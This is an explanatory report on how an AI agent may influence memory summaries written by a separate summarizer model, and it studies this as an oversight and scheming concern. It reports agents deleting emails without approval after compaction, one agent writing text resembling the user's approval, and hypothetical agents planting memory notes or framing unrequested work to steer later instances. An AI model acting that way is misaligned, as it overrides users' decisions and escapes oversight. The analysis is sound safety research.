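# How an AI Agent Influences Memory Summaries Written by Another Model

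## How another model comes to write an agent's memory

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web search or a code editor and reading the results. Between steps, the model retains only the text in its context window, which is limited in size. Long tasks produce more text than the window holds, so developers replace the older part of the record with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The summary is often the only record of earlier work that the agent has later in the task or in a later run. Many systems have the agent write the summary itself, but others use a different model, which raises the AI safety question of how much influence the agent still has over a summary it did not write.

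### The compaction cycle

Developers call replacing a long history with a shorter text "compaction". The obvious reason to do it is that a model's context window is limited. GPT-5 accepts up to 272,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) of input, according to OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a since-archived guide to agent memory. Several newer Claude models accept a million, according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code.

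Bigger context windows do not remove the need for summaries. Response quality falls as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. Long histories also cost more, because an agent normally sends its whole history to the model again at every step. If each step adds about the same amount of text, the total that the model reads grows with the square of the number of steps. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent that kept its full history on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and it read 4.1 million tokens per task.

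One cycle of compaction works as follows. The details come from the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Compaction*, which documents a service that compacts conversations on the company's servers.

1. The history grows. It consists of the user's messages, the results of tool calls and the agent's own outputs.
2. The history passes a threshold. The default is 150,000 tokens, and a developer can lower it to 50,000.
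3. A model reads the history under a summarizing prompt. The default prompt presents the history as a partial transcript that the model itself has written, with a request for anything that would help it continue, such as the state of the work, the next steps and the lessons so far.
4. The summary replaces the old turns. The software drops every message that came before it.
5. The agent continues from the summary until the history reaches the threshold again. The next pass then covers the old summary along with the new turns, so an item from the start of a long job has to survive every pass.

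Compaction removes most of the text. When Zhang and colleagues triggered it at 32,000 tokens, the agents' own summaries were 91% shorter than the web-search histories they replaced and 74% shorter than the coding histories.

After compaction, Claude Code reloads up to five of the files it read or edited in the session, choosing the most recently modified, so their contents don't depend on the summary. A user can also name a focus for the summary, and this overrides the system's guess about what is important. The agent depends on the summarizer for the rest, and OpenAI lists as a drawback that summarization can drop details, including constraints, or give them the wrong weight.

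### Memory within a session and across sessions

Compaction keeps a single session going but does not by itself carry information into later sessions. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term memory, which holds the context and intermediate results that the current task needs, from long-term memory, which stores experiences, knowledge and skills for later interactions.

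Anthropic explains that each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window and that two kinds of file carry knowledge into it: instructions the user has written, and an "auto memory" of notes Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. The auto memory is an example of direct writing, in which the agent adds text to memory without another model deciding on it.

The two kinds of memory can feed each other. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, has a separate setting for each, but by default its compaction software first extracts facts from the turns it is about to remove and appends them to long-term memory files. It also saves the raw messages to a log that the agent can search later. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, triggers compaction by default at 90% of the context window and can warn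 the agent beforehand to save what it needs to memory. A compaction summary reaches the same instance of the agent (one run, with its own context) a moment later, while a long-term memory entry reaches instances that may have no other information about the session it came from.

### Who holds the pen

Four arrangements for authorship are in use.

The agent can write its own summary. In Anthropic's threshold compaction, the model that does the task also writes the summary, and the May 2026 version offered no option to substitute a cheaper model. Because the same model does both jobs, it occasionally calls one of its tools when it should be writing the summary. Anthropic advises developers who run into this to supply a prompt that forbids tool calls.

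The agent's own model can also write the summary, in a separate call with a different prompt. AgentScope sends the older part of the conversation to a model with a template for the session's intent, a summary, the artifacts produced and the next steps. The agent's model fills in the template unless the developer names another. In that default case, the agent and the summarizer differ only in their instructions and role, because they share the same weights (the numbers set in training) and any tendencies that training produced.

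A separate model can write the summary. deepset's *SummarizationCompactor*, an experimental component of the Haystack framework, requires the developer to supply a model, and the worked example uses the small gpt-5.4-nano. This summarizer receives only the messages that its summary will replace, as a transcript with each line labeled as user, assistant or tool. It does not receive the user's latest request, which stays in the conversation word for word, or the contents of attached files, only their names and types. Its default instruction is to write short sections on the objective, decisions and constraints, completed work, identifiers and unresolved work. The OpenAI guide of 2025 already paired models in this way, with GPT-4o summarizing for an agent that ran on GPT-5, and Anthropic now lists the developer's own summarizer as an alternative to its service.

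Finally, a background process can extract entries from finished sessions. OpenAI's *Memories* (May 2026 version) describes an optional feature of this kind in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a conversation has been idle for long enough, Codex saves useful information from it in local memory files and removes secrets from them. One model extracts entries from each conversation, and another consolidates them across conversations. Users can choose both models, so neither has to be the one that did the work. Users can also exclude any conversation that used web search or outside tools as a source of memories.

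Users cannot always read what an agent will remember. When OpenAI's servers compact a conversation, for example, they return an encrypted item that OpenAI says is not intended for humans to interpret.

### SumOne, a summarizer trained for the job

The separate models in these products are general-purpose models prompted to write summaries. Researchers have also trained models specifically for this task. A recent example is SumOne, which Zhang and colleagues at Peking University released in November 2026. It has two billion parameters, making it much smaller than the agents it summarizes for.

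What should such a model learn from? Nobody has a reference copy of the ideal summary. Earlier trained summarizers typically learned from how well an agent performed with their summaries, which ties them to that agent or to its tasks. Zhang and colleagues instead test whether another model can recover the lost history from the summary. SumOne reads the part of a history that is about to go and writes a summary of it. The training software cuts the same history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, receives the visible half, the recent turns and the summary, and tries to write out the hidden blocks. A third model compares each attempt with the original and gives it two scores: recall, the share of the original content that the attempt recovered, and precision, the share of the attempt that the original supports. The reward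 for a summary S is

R(S) = Q(S) − λ · |S| / L_max

Here Q(S) is recall plus precision, averaged over the hidden blocks, |S| is the length of the summary, L_max is the maximum length allowed, and λ sets how heavily length is penalized. Without this penalty, the best strategy would be to copy most of the history. SumOne writes eight candidate summaries of each history, and reinforcement learning shifts it toward those that score above the group's average. The second model can guess some hidden text from its surroundings regardless of the summary, so better scores have to come from what the summary adds. Training used about 5,000 histories, split roughly evenly between web search and software engineering.

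This reward does not depend on who wrote a block. A passage of the agent's commentary counts as much as a user's instruction of the same length, and because the blocks are roughly equal in size, the source that fills more of the history accounts for more of the reward.

Zhang and colleagues then compared SumOne with other ways of handling the history, using one agent model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B). They ran the comparison on SWE-bench Verified and on DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions that require long web searches. SWE-bench Verified is scored by the share of bugs fixed, and DeepSearchQA is scored by F1, which combines the precision and recall of the answers.

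| How the history is handled | Search score | Cost per question | Coding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history kept | 0.52 | $0.170 | 0.63 | $0.286 |
| Oldest turns deleted | 0.16 | $0.047 | 0.46 | $0.097 |
| Agent's self-written summary | 0.44 | $0.044 | 0.56 | $0.082 |
| Untrained 2B model | 0.29 | $0.031 | 0.51 | $0.073 |
| CoMem (trained on agent behavior) | 0.32 | $0.036 | 0.57 | $0.065 |
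| SumOne | 0.48 | $0.038 | 0.59 | $0.071 |

SumOne scores three or four points higher than the agent's own summaries and costs about 14% less overall. Compared with keeping the full history, it scores four points lower and costs 75 to 78% less. This second saving is probably overstated, because the estimates use list prices and ignore the discounts that providers give for text a model has already processed. An agent that keeps its whole history would benefit most from those discounts.

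A three-point lead reported without an error range would be weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing because SumOne also beat the self-written summary on both benchmarks with each of four other agent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. SumOne did not always win, however. The two tied at 0.47 on search when the agent ran inside the Codex software, and the agent's own summaries did slightly better, at 0.57 against 0.55, after further reinforcement learning on search tasks. This last result may suggest that an agent can learn to write good notes for itself.

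The untrained 2B model in the table is the one SumOne was trained from. Given the same prompt as SumOne, it does clearly worse than the agent's self-written summary, so the gain comes from training rather than from simply moving the job to another model. Even with training, the summaries lose a lot of information. On LongMemEval-S, a test of questions about long past conversations, SumOne scored 0.47, while a model with the full history scored 0.77.

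### Why authorship matters to worries about scheming

In the AI safety literature, scheming means strategically appearing aligned while pursuing a hidden goal. The goal is typically a beyond-episode goal, meaning one about outcomes after the current task or session ends. For example, if an agent that maintains a company's software came to want wider permissions for later versions of itself, it would have a reason to behave well today and wait. An agent that cared only about finishing the present task would have far less to gain from waiting.

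Such an aim could come from training, in which case it is in the weights and every instance has it from the start, whatever the memory files contain. But an aim could also arise during a session, from something the agent read or a conclusion it reached. That aim exists only in the context, so it ends with the session unless something carries it over. Memory is the most direct way for that to happen, though whether goals actually spread between instances this way is disputed. An agent that writes its own memory could pass the aim on by writing it down or by leaving advice that serves it.

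An external summarizer looks attractive here because it is a separate model that does not share the agent's context and need not share its weights. It reads the session as a document to condense. Its developer can choose it, test it and keep it unchanged while the agents around it change. If it writes the memory, the agent no longer decides what its successors read, and an aim that arose in one session would enter the memory only if a summarizer with no stake in that aim included it.

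Zhang and colleagues make no such claim for SumOne. They argue for it on cost and performance, and deepset likewise presents its component as a way to shorten the context. Developers may well adopt external summarizers for those reasons alone, in which case any gain in safety would be a by-product. That gain depends on the agent not deciding what is in the summary, which doesn't follow from the fact that another model writes it. The summarizer works from the history, and the agent wrote a good part of that.

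## The argument that the agent keeps editorial influence

The argument has four premises.

1. The external summarizer reads text that the agent wrote.
2. What the summarizer keeps depends on how the agent wrote that text, as well as on what happened in the session.
3. The agent has latitude, because several different outputs would often serve the task equally well.
4. Later instances act on the summary.

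If all four are true, the agent keeps some editorial influence over its memory. By choosing between outputs that are equally good for the task, it can change what the summary contains, and therefore what later instances do. It can do this without wanting to, for example by ending every report with suggested improvements out of habit.

### The case for each premise

Premise 1 follows from what compaction is, and in long autonomous jobs very little of the history comes from the user. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to users' standing instructions when a model summarizes a long session. Its web-research sessions averaged about 310 turns, only one of them from the user. The rest were the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. The agent didn't write the results, so its share of the text is smaller than the turn count suggests.

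Premise 2 is likely to hold because the summarizer usually cannot open the codebase or ask the user what matters, so it has to judge importance from the record. According to Wang and colleagues, summarizers prioritize objectives, the state of the work and next steps. A test log shows which tests pass, but the next step often appears only in the agent's own prose. Experiments also support the premise. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that whether a user's instruction survived varied with how it was framed and where it appeared in the history.

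Premise 3 is about the choices a task leaves open. A request to repair some tests determines which tests have to pass at the end, but not the order of the final report, how often the agent restates its plan, or which of several unresolved issues it mentions last. Here, two outputs serve the task equally well if the user would have no reason to prefer one over the other. The premise covers only choices between such outputs, so the argument doesn't depend on the agent doing the work badly or lying about it. Those would also change its memory, but they would harm the task and someone might notice. An agent that writes a page of prose has many more equally good options than one that fills in a form.

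Premise 4 has formal and experimental support. After compaction, the agent has only the summary, and according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), later passes can only discard more. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the loss using probability. An agent with the full history h could estimate the state s of its task as P(s | h), but with only a memory m, its estimate is P(s | m), which averages over all the histories that could have produced m. If two histories require different actions but produce the same summary, the agent can no longer tell which one occurred.

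Wang and colleagues showed the practical effect by asking an agent to suggest emails for deletion and telling it not to act until the user approved. After 100,000 tokens, a model summarized the session, and the agent then received a short message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30. Only 25 of the summaries kept the instruction. Two of those 25 sessions ended in deletions, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the instruction was missing. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five continuation messages, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials, but the difference is large. When the user repeated the constraint after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

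Premise 4 connects the argument to worries about scheming across sessions. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* imagines an AI that in some contexts objects to how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Most instances do little about it, but occasionally one leaves a prominent note in memory to make later instances care more, and over many sessions an occasional leaning becomes a lasting aim. A desire for long-term influence may be especially likely to spread, because an instance that has it has a reason to pass it on. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knows of no clear example. The scenario also assumes that the AI writes to memory itself. With an external summarizer, the instance would have to get another model to include its note, and its chance of success would depend on how much it influences the summary.

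### A measure of editorial influence

The word "some" in the conclusion could mean anything from a trace to full control. The following measure, which is this report's own, makes it more exact. For an item x, such as a fact, a warning or a task,

E(x) = max P(x ∈ S | o) − min P(x ∈ S | o)

Here S is the summary, and o ranges over the outputs that the agent could produce in the same situation and that would serve the task equally well. E(x) is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities that x appears in the summary across these outputs.

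The measure uses probabilities because a summarizer can return different summaries of the same history. Zhang and colleagues, who built SumOne, describe a summary as a draw from a distribution, S ~ π(· | C, H), where H is the history about to be removed and C is the context that stays. The agent's choice of output changes H, which changes the probability for each item.

E(x) is zero when the agent's choice of output doesn't change how often the summarizer keeps x, including when the summarizer always keeps x or always drops it. *KVMem* (2026) notes that because compaction loses information, two different histories can have the same compact version. If every output available to the agent led to the same summary, its influence would be zero for every item. E(x) is 1 when the agent writes to memory directly, because it can include x or leave it out and no other model affects the result.

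In practice nobody can test every possible output. A researcher can take two equally good outputs, run the summarizer many times on each history, and count how often x appears. Apart from sampling error, the gap between the two rates is a lower bound on E(x), since a third output might produce a larger gap. The summarizer may reword x, so counting also requires judging whether x is present. Wang and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4, to make these judgments and checked them against those of a second model and a human annotator.

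E(x) measures what the agent could do, which may be far more than it ever does. It also doesn't account for whether x matters. An agent might have a lot of influence over whether the summary mentions a file name and almost none over whether it mentions a failed security check.

### The billing tests

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix twelve failing tests in a company's billing software. The agent finds that three fail because an old library rounds currency amounts inconsistently, and it works around the problem. It also comes to favor moving the whole project to a newer library, which the user has not asked for.

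After finishing the work, the agent could write either of two reports. Both include the same facts: all twelve tests pass, three needed a workaround for the rounding problem, and a newer library would avoid it. In report A, the agent mentions the library in the middle and ends with the repaired tests. In report B, it ends by calling migrating to the newer library "the main open task". Both reports are accurate, since nothing else is left to do, and a user who wanted working tests would be equally happy with either. But the ending of report B presents an opinion about the code as unfinished work.

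An external summarizer now writes the memory entry. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) includes a compaction prompt with set headings, among them "Decisions", "Open TODOs" and "Pending user asks". Under a prompt like this, the migration in report B clearly belongs under "Open TODOs", while the library in report A might get a line about the workaround, or nothing. "Pending user asks" is only for the user's own unresolved requests, so the migration should not appear there, and a careful reader could infer from its absence that the user never asked for it. But an entry under "Open TODOs" does not in itself show who thought the work was needed.

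Suppose, for example, that the developer runs the summarizer 100 times on each history, and the migration appears as a task in 80 of the summaries based on report B and in 10 of those based on report A. The agent's influence over that item is then at least about 0.7.

That figure is for one pass. If each later compaction keeps the item with probability 0.9, however it got there, and nothing restores it once it is gone, the gap after five more passes is 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. The agent's influence would fade in this way if it never returned to the subject, but it may well return. An instance that opens the memory next week and finds the migration listed as open work might start on it or mention it in its own report, and the next summarizer would then have new text about it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the general form of this loop, in which the agent's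 decisions determine what goes into memory, the contents of memory shape later decisions, and one bad entry can affect many later steps.

### Causing, influencing, editing and authoring

People use several verbs for an agent's relation to its memory, and they make claims of different strength.

The agent causes its summary just by doing the work, because the summary would have been different without that work. It has editorial influence if it can change the summary's contents while the events stay the same, as it does when it chooses report B. Editing means deciding what to keep, cut or reword in an existing text. The summarizer edits the history, but the agent does not edit the summary unless the software lets it revise the result. An author chooses both the content and the words, so the agent is the author of its final report and of any sentence the summarizer copies from it, but not of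 the summary as a whole.

"Editorial influence" here means the agent's influence over another model's editing. The argument supports only this claim, not the conclusion that the agent secretly writes its own memory.

The sociologist Goffman's essay "Footing," in *Forms of Talk* (1981), divides the ordinary idea of a speaker more finely, into three roles. The animator speaks the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. In casual conversation, one person usually fills all three roles. But when an interpreter translates a politician's speech as it is given, the interpreter is the animator, the author may be a speechwriter who wrote the original, and the politician is the principal.

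A news story based on a press release is a good test case for this scheme, because one party supplies a text and another rewrites it for readers, most of whom will see only the rewrite. *Preformulating the News*, a linguistic study of press releases, calls them "projected" discourse, meaning that they reach their real audience indirectly. A press office typically refers to its organization in the third person and opens the release with a headline and a summary paragraph, so that a journalist can reuse the text with little change.

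The journalist or newspaper is clearly the animator of the resulting story, but the author is harder to identify. Goffman defines the author as whoever selects both the sentiment and the wording. If the press office claims in the release that wine causes cancer and the journalist rewords the claim, the press office has selected the sentiment and the journalist the wording, so neither fully qualifies. The principal is also uncertain, since the scientists, the university and the newspaper may all be committed to the claim to some degree.

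An external summary divides the roles in much the same way. The summarizer writes the text and chooses most of the words, while the agent may have selected some of the judgments, such as the view that the migration is the main open task. Attribution can keep these roles distinct. Teaching material from the Open University describes how the journalist Martin Bashir somewhat distanced himself from sensitive claims in a television interview by presenting them as something newspapers had suggested. A summarizer could likewise write that the agent considers the migration the main open task. If it writes only "main open task: migration", the later instance can't tell that this was one agent's opinion.

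### How much passes from press release to news story

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, measured how closely news stories follow press releases. They collected 462 releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They coded each text for advice to readers, causal claims drawn from correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from studies of animals, cells or simulations. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. Depending on the category, 33 to 40% of the releases were exaggerated.

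| Type of exaggeration | Stories exaggerated when the release was | Stories exaggerated when the release was not | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 41 points | 6.5 |
| Causal claims | 81% | 18% | 63 points | 20 |
| Conclusions about humans | 86% | 10% | 76 points | 56 |

The difference column, like E(x), is how often a claim appears downstream given one input minus how often it appears given another. But it is not an estimate of E(x), even for journalism, because the exaggerated and unexaggerated releases were about different studies. Sumner and colleagues point out that their results are correlational. Some journal articles might lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. Sumner and colleagues still think that releases play a part, because other research identifies them as the main source of science news. The third row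 is the least certain, since it rests on only 48 releases that led to news.

The comparison with press releases also differs from the argument about agents because an exaggerated release is less accurate than a restrained one, whereas reports A and B are equally good. Caveats are a closer comparison, since a press office can add one without making the release less accurate. Caveats were rare in the releases, but Sumner and colleagues found a clear association between caveats in releases and caveats in the news. Exaggeration did not bring significantly more coverage. For example, 59% of releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one story, compared with 52% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Press offices may therefore have had more freedom in wording their releases than they thought, although the study can't show how much coverage the same release would have received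 with different wording.

The study makes it plausible that a source can affect what someone else writes, even when the writer has professional standards and is free to ignore the source. We cannot infer from it how strong the effect is with language models.

### Three conceptual objections

Even someone who accepts all four premises might object that "influence" is the wrong word for what they describe.

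One objection is that an agent doesn't write a record just by being its subject, much as a patient doesn't write or edit their own medical chart. The objection is right about authorship and about whatever the summarizer takes directly from tool results. If the log shows twelve passing tests, for example, the agent is only the subject of that line.

But patients also tell doctors things. Gill (2023), in *Footing*, discusses a recorded consultation in which a woman mentions that she once had blood transfusions and was never tested for AIDS. She presents this, with some amusement, as her children's worry rather than her own, which gives the doctor the facts without making her seem to be looking for an illness. She has chosen how the matter came up, whatever the doctor then writes down. A source's freedom to do this depends on the encounter. Goffman describes clinics where a mother speaks only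 to answer the doctor's questions, which leaves her little choice of subject. A working agent is usually much freer, since it writes at length before the summarizer reads the history. The objection shows that the agent does not write its own memory, but the agent may still be the main source of the information in it.

**The point is trivial because every action affects the record of it.** If the agent repairs a test, the summary will probably mention the repair. Calling that influence would only restate that summaries describe what happened.

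The measure is meant to exclude this case. It holds the events and the quality of the work fixed and counts only the variation that remains. That variation can be zero, for example if the summarizer reads only the user's messages, so the claim could be false of a given system and is not trivial. The objection is still partly right. It would be surprising if E(x) were exactly zero for every item in an ordinary system, so finding that an agent has "some" influence is not very informative. An influence of 0.02 over a minor detail hardly matters, while 0.7 over what the next instance takes to be its task could matter a lot. The argument matters for safety only once someone has measured the size of the influence for items that would change later behavior.

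**The summarizer's independent judgment ends the agent's influence.** On this view, once another model has read the history and decided what to keep, the summary is that model's doing. Journalism shows that an intermediary can depart a long way from its source. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* compared 100 headlines on the website of the official journal for German physicians with the press releases behind them, and the strength of the claim matched in only 41. Of the 78 headlines that made an unqualified causal claim, 46 had a release that did not, so the editors or someone else along the way had strengthened the claim.

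The objection is right that an agent did not write its memory if it cannot predict the wording, and it would be unfair to hold the agent responsible for an exaggeration that the summarizer added. But the agent still has influence if what it wrote affects the summarizer's judgment. A good lawyer can improve a client's chances even though the judge decides independently. In the billing example, the summarizer may weigh every line of the history carefully and still list the migration more often after report B, because a phrase like "the main open task" is good evidence of what a successor needs to know. The agent loses its influence over an item only when the summarizer decides on grounds that the agent's wording doesn't affect, such as the user's request or the test output.

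## How repetition, position and emphasis change what is kept

The most detailed evidence on how wording affects what a summarizer keeps comes from Wang and colleagues, who varied where an instruction appeared in a long history, how many times it appeared and how strongly it was phrased. They tested users' instructions, not text written by an agent, so their results may not apply to agents.

In an inbox experiment, the agent that later deleted emails without approval had a mailbox of 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens, and could not read all of it before compaction. In one session, the summary omitted the instruction to wait and changed the task from suggesting what to delete to deleting promotional and spam emails. In another, the user repeated the constraint after compaction, but the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email.

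### How often summarizers keep an instruction

For the main study, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as "When you give measurements, use metric, not imperial." They added each constraint to 50 long histories in each of three scenarios (chat, tool use and web research), which gave 750 tests per scenario for most summarizers. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, roughly 80% of a 128,000-token context window. To reach that length, the researchers joined several tool-use sessions, or more than a hundred chats, on similar topics. Each web research history was a single session.

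The constraint appeared in the user's first message, introduced with "For the rest of this session," except in tests of position or wording. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint. In a blind check of 50 summaries, its judgments all matched a human annotator's.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
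| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less useful tokens) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The Pi prompt, which the agent framework OpenClaw uses, has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, but Anthropic's default prompt does not. GPT-5.4-mini worked on longer histories, of about 220,000 tokens, and had only 300 tests per scenario.

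The average of these 24 rates is 17%, the paper's headline result, but it combines very different cases. The first two methods don't write summaries. The open-weight models that do kept about 9% of the constraints on average, and GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%. Changing the prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's retention from 26% to 98% in research sessions and lowered it from 28% to 7% in chats. A measurement of an agent's influence on one summarizer under one prompt might therefore be far off for a different summarizer or prompt.

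Wang and colleagues also tested whether a constraint still affected behavior. They gave a model a request with two possible responses, one of which broke the constraint, and calculated

ER = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_top − c_none)

Here c_comp is how often the model chose the compliant response after compaction, c_none is the same rate with a full history that never contained the constraint, and c_top is the rate when the constraint came right after the summary. In the tool-use scenario, with gpt-oss under the Pi prompt, these rates were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%. ER was therefore about 0.28, which means compaction removed nearly three quarters of the constraint's possible effect on behavior.

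Losses can be much smaller in ordinary use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints and found that 81% survived the next compaction. Summaries omitted 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Some of the agent's own suggestions, such as a feature to add next, resemble requirements for what to build, so they may be more likely to be kept.

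How much a summary keeps also depends on which model writes it. In a separate test, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, and each agent summarized its own work. The summarizing prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but Claude Opus 4.6 still dropped an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

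### Later text usually survives better

To test position, Wang and colleagues put an identically worded constraint in the first, middle or last user message. With gpt-oss and the Pi prompt in the tool-use scenario, summaries kept the constraint 36% of the time when it was in the first message, 57% when it was in the middle one and 80% when it was in the last.

Most of the summarizers did better with later text. Wang and colleagues describe the tool-use scenario as an exception and attribute this to its many tool calls and reasoning turns. But the figures above come from that scenario and rise steeply as the position gets later, so the exception can't apply to every summarizer there. The research sessions can't be used to compare positions because they have only one user message, which puts all three positions in the same place.

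Wang and colleagues think closeness to the summarizing instruction explains the effect. Their instruction comes immediately after the history, so a constraint in the last message is right next to it. They tested this explanation by cutting the histories to 50,000 tokens, which brings the first message much closer to the instruction but hardly moves the last one. Retention rose by 23 points for the first message, 13 for the middle one and 1 for the last. The gain should not have depended on position like this if only the type and wording of a constraint mattered.

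The result fits their explanation but does not prove it. The last message was already at 80%, so it had less room to improve. Late text is also more likely to describe the current state of the work, which summarizers look for regardless of where the instruction is placed. Putting the instruction before the history would help separate the two explanations.

### Why the first news article has an advantage

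Research on summarizing several documents has found the opposite effect. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The model summarized every set in all six possible orders, and Ma compared the summaries with the articles.

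Summaries were closer in meaning to an article when that article came first, whatever its stance. Similarity did not differ reliably between second and third place. Position accounted for only about 4 to 7% of the variation in similarity of meaning, and it had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual support.

A similar difference appears within single documents. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the summaries' average similarity to the beginning of the source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860, compared with 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Other studies found that the middle is covered least. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) reports this for every base model tested, and *ARC* (2025) reports it for summaries of long legal cases.

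One likely reason for the disagreement is how full the context window was. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) placed a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked models questions about it. When the input filled no more than half the window, models did better with passages at the start or end than in the middle. With longer inputs, the advantage of the start faded, but the advantage of the end remained. Ma's three articles totalled at most about 4,800 words, whereas Wang and colleagues used histories that nearly filled the window.

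But this can't be the whole explanation, because the first message still scored lowest in the shorter histories that Wang and colleagues tested, which filled only about 40% of a 128,000-token window. It scored 59%, compared with 70% for the middle and 81% for the last. In addition, Veseli and colleagues tested question answering, which may not follow the same pattern as summarization.

Being close to the summarizing instruction may also help an article. Ma's prompt begins "Please read three news articles," which suggests that the instruction came before the articles, so this effect would favor the first one. Evidence from video summaries makes this less convincing. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, put the instruction first and tested nine models on sets of two or four videos, but found no general advantage for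 earlier videos. For example, given two short videos of household activities, GPT-5.4 covered the first better and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second.

The tasks also differ. Three articles on one subject are equally current, and the first may shape how the model presents the others. In a working session, later text often makes earlier text outdated, since a test that failed in the morning may pass by the afternoon. It therefore makes sense for a summarizer asked for the current state and next steps to favor the end of the session.

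So the advantage of late text may depend on how full the context window is. An agent with a million-token window that compacts at 150,000 tokens has filled only 15% of it, and its summary might keep more of the early history than summaries did in these experiments.

### Repetition helps up to a point

Wang and colleagues tested repetition in the chat scenario, using gpt-oss with Anthropic's prompt. Each history had about 257 user messages, and they added the same constraint to randomly chosen ones. Retention rose quickly over the first ten copies and leveled off after around thirty.

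Part of this gain may come from position, because extra copies also tend to put the constraint closer to the summarizing instruction. If m copies fall at random places in a history, the average distance from the last copy to the end is about 1/(m + 1) of the total length. That is half the history for one copy, 9% for ten and 3% for thirty, so the first few extra copies make most of the difference. The experiment does not separate the effect of position from the effect of repetition. A fairer test would keep the last copy in the same place and vary only the number before it.

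Repeating an instruction also cannot increase its retention indefinitely, because a summary needs to state it only once. OpenClaw's compaction prompt, reproduced in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, includes an instruction to remove duplicate details when revising an earlier summary.

In long autonomous jobs, the agent has far more chances to repeat itself than the user does. If the user writes one message at the start and the agent restates its plan every few steps, the plan appears throughout the session, but the user's instructions appear only at the beginning.

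### Emphasis has a smaller effect

Wang and colleagues tested two additions to a constraint in the tool-use scenario, the opening "This is an important constraint:" and the phrase "For the rest of this session."

| Summarizer | Neither | "Important" | "Rest of session" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Anthropic prompt | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss, Anthropic prompt | 9.1% | 22.0% | 18.5% | 24.1% |
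| gpt-oss, Pi prompt | 24.4% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 37.1% |

Adding five words to call the constraint important raised retention by 13 or 14 percentage points with gpt-oss. That is a substantial gain for such a short addition, but it is less than a third of the difference between the first and last positions with the same model under the Pi prompt. The Qwen3 rate more than doubled, but only from about 7 to 15 summaries out of 750, which could be chance. The Qwen3 result also shows that emphasis can have little effect when a summarizer drops nearly all constraints of this kind.

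Using both phrases was only slightly better than using one, perhaps because each makes clear that the sentence is a standing rule and not part of the immediate request. If so, the summarizer is responding to useful information as well as to a strong tone. A careful summarizer could also treat a user's emphasis differently from an agent's, because the user is entitled to decide which constraints are important, while an agent that calls its own suggestion important is only giving an opinion.

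### From the user's messages to the agent's own text

In all these tests, Wang and colleagues inserted text only into user messages. An agent could plausibly get the same effects through its reports and comments, because the summarizer reads both kinds of text in the same history. This is an inference, however, and models may give a user's instructions more weight than an agent's remarks.

The closest evidence comes from 126 constraints that Wang and colleagues found in real GitHub issues, and from the sessions in which coding agents worked on those issues. Each session had about 230 turns, only one of them from the user. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of these constraints, but most kept a larger share of them than of the inserted constraints. Agents sometimes restated a constraint while working, so it reappeared later in the history. Wang and colleagues connect this with the benefit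 of repetition.

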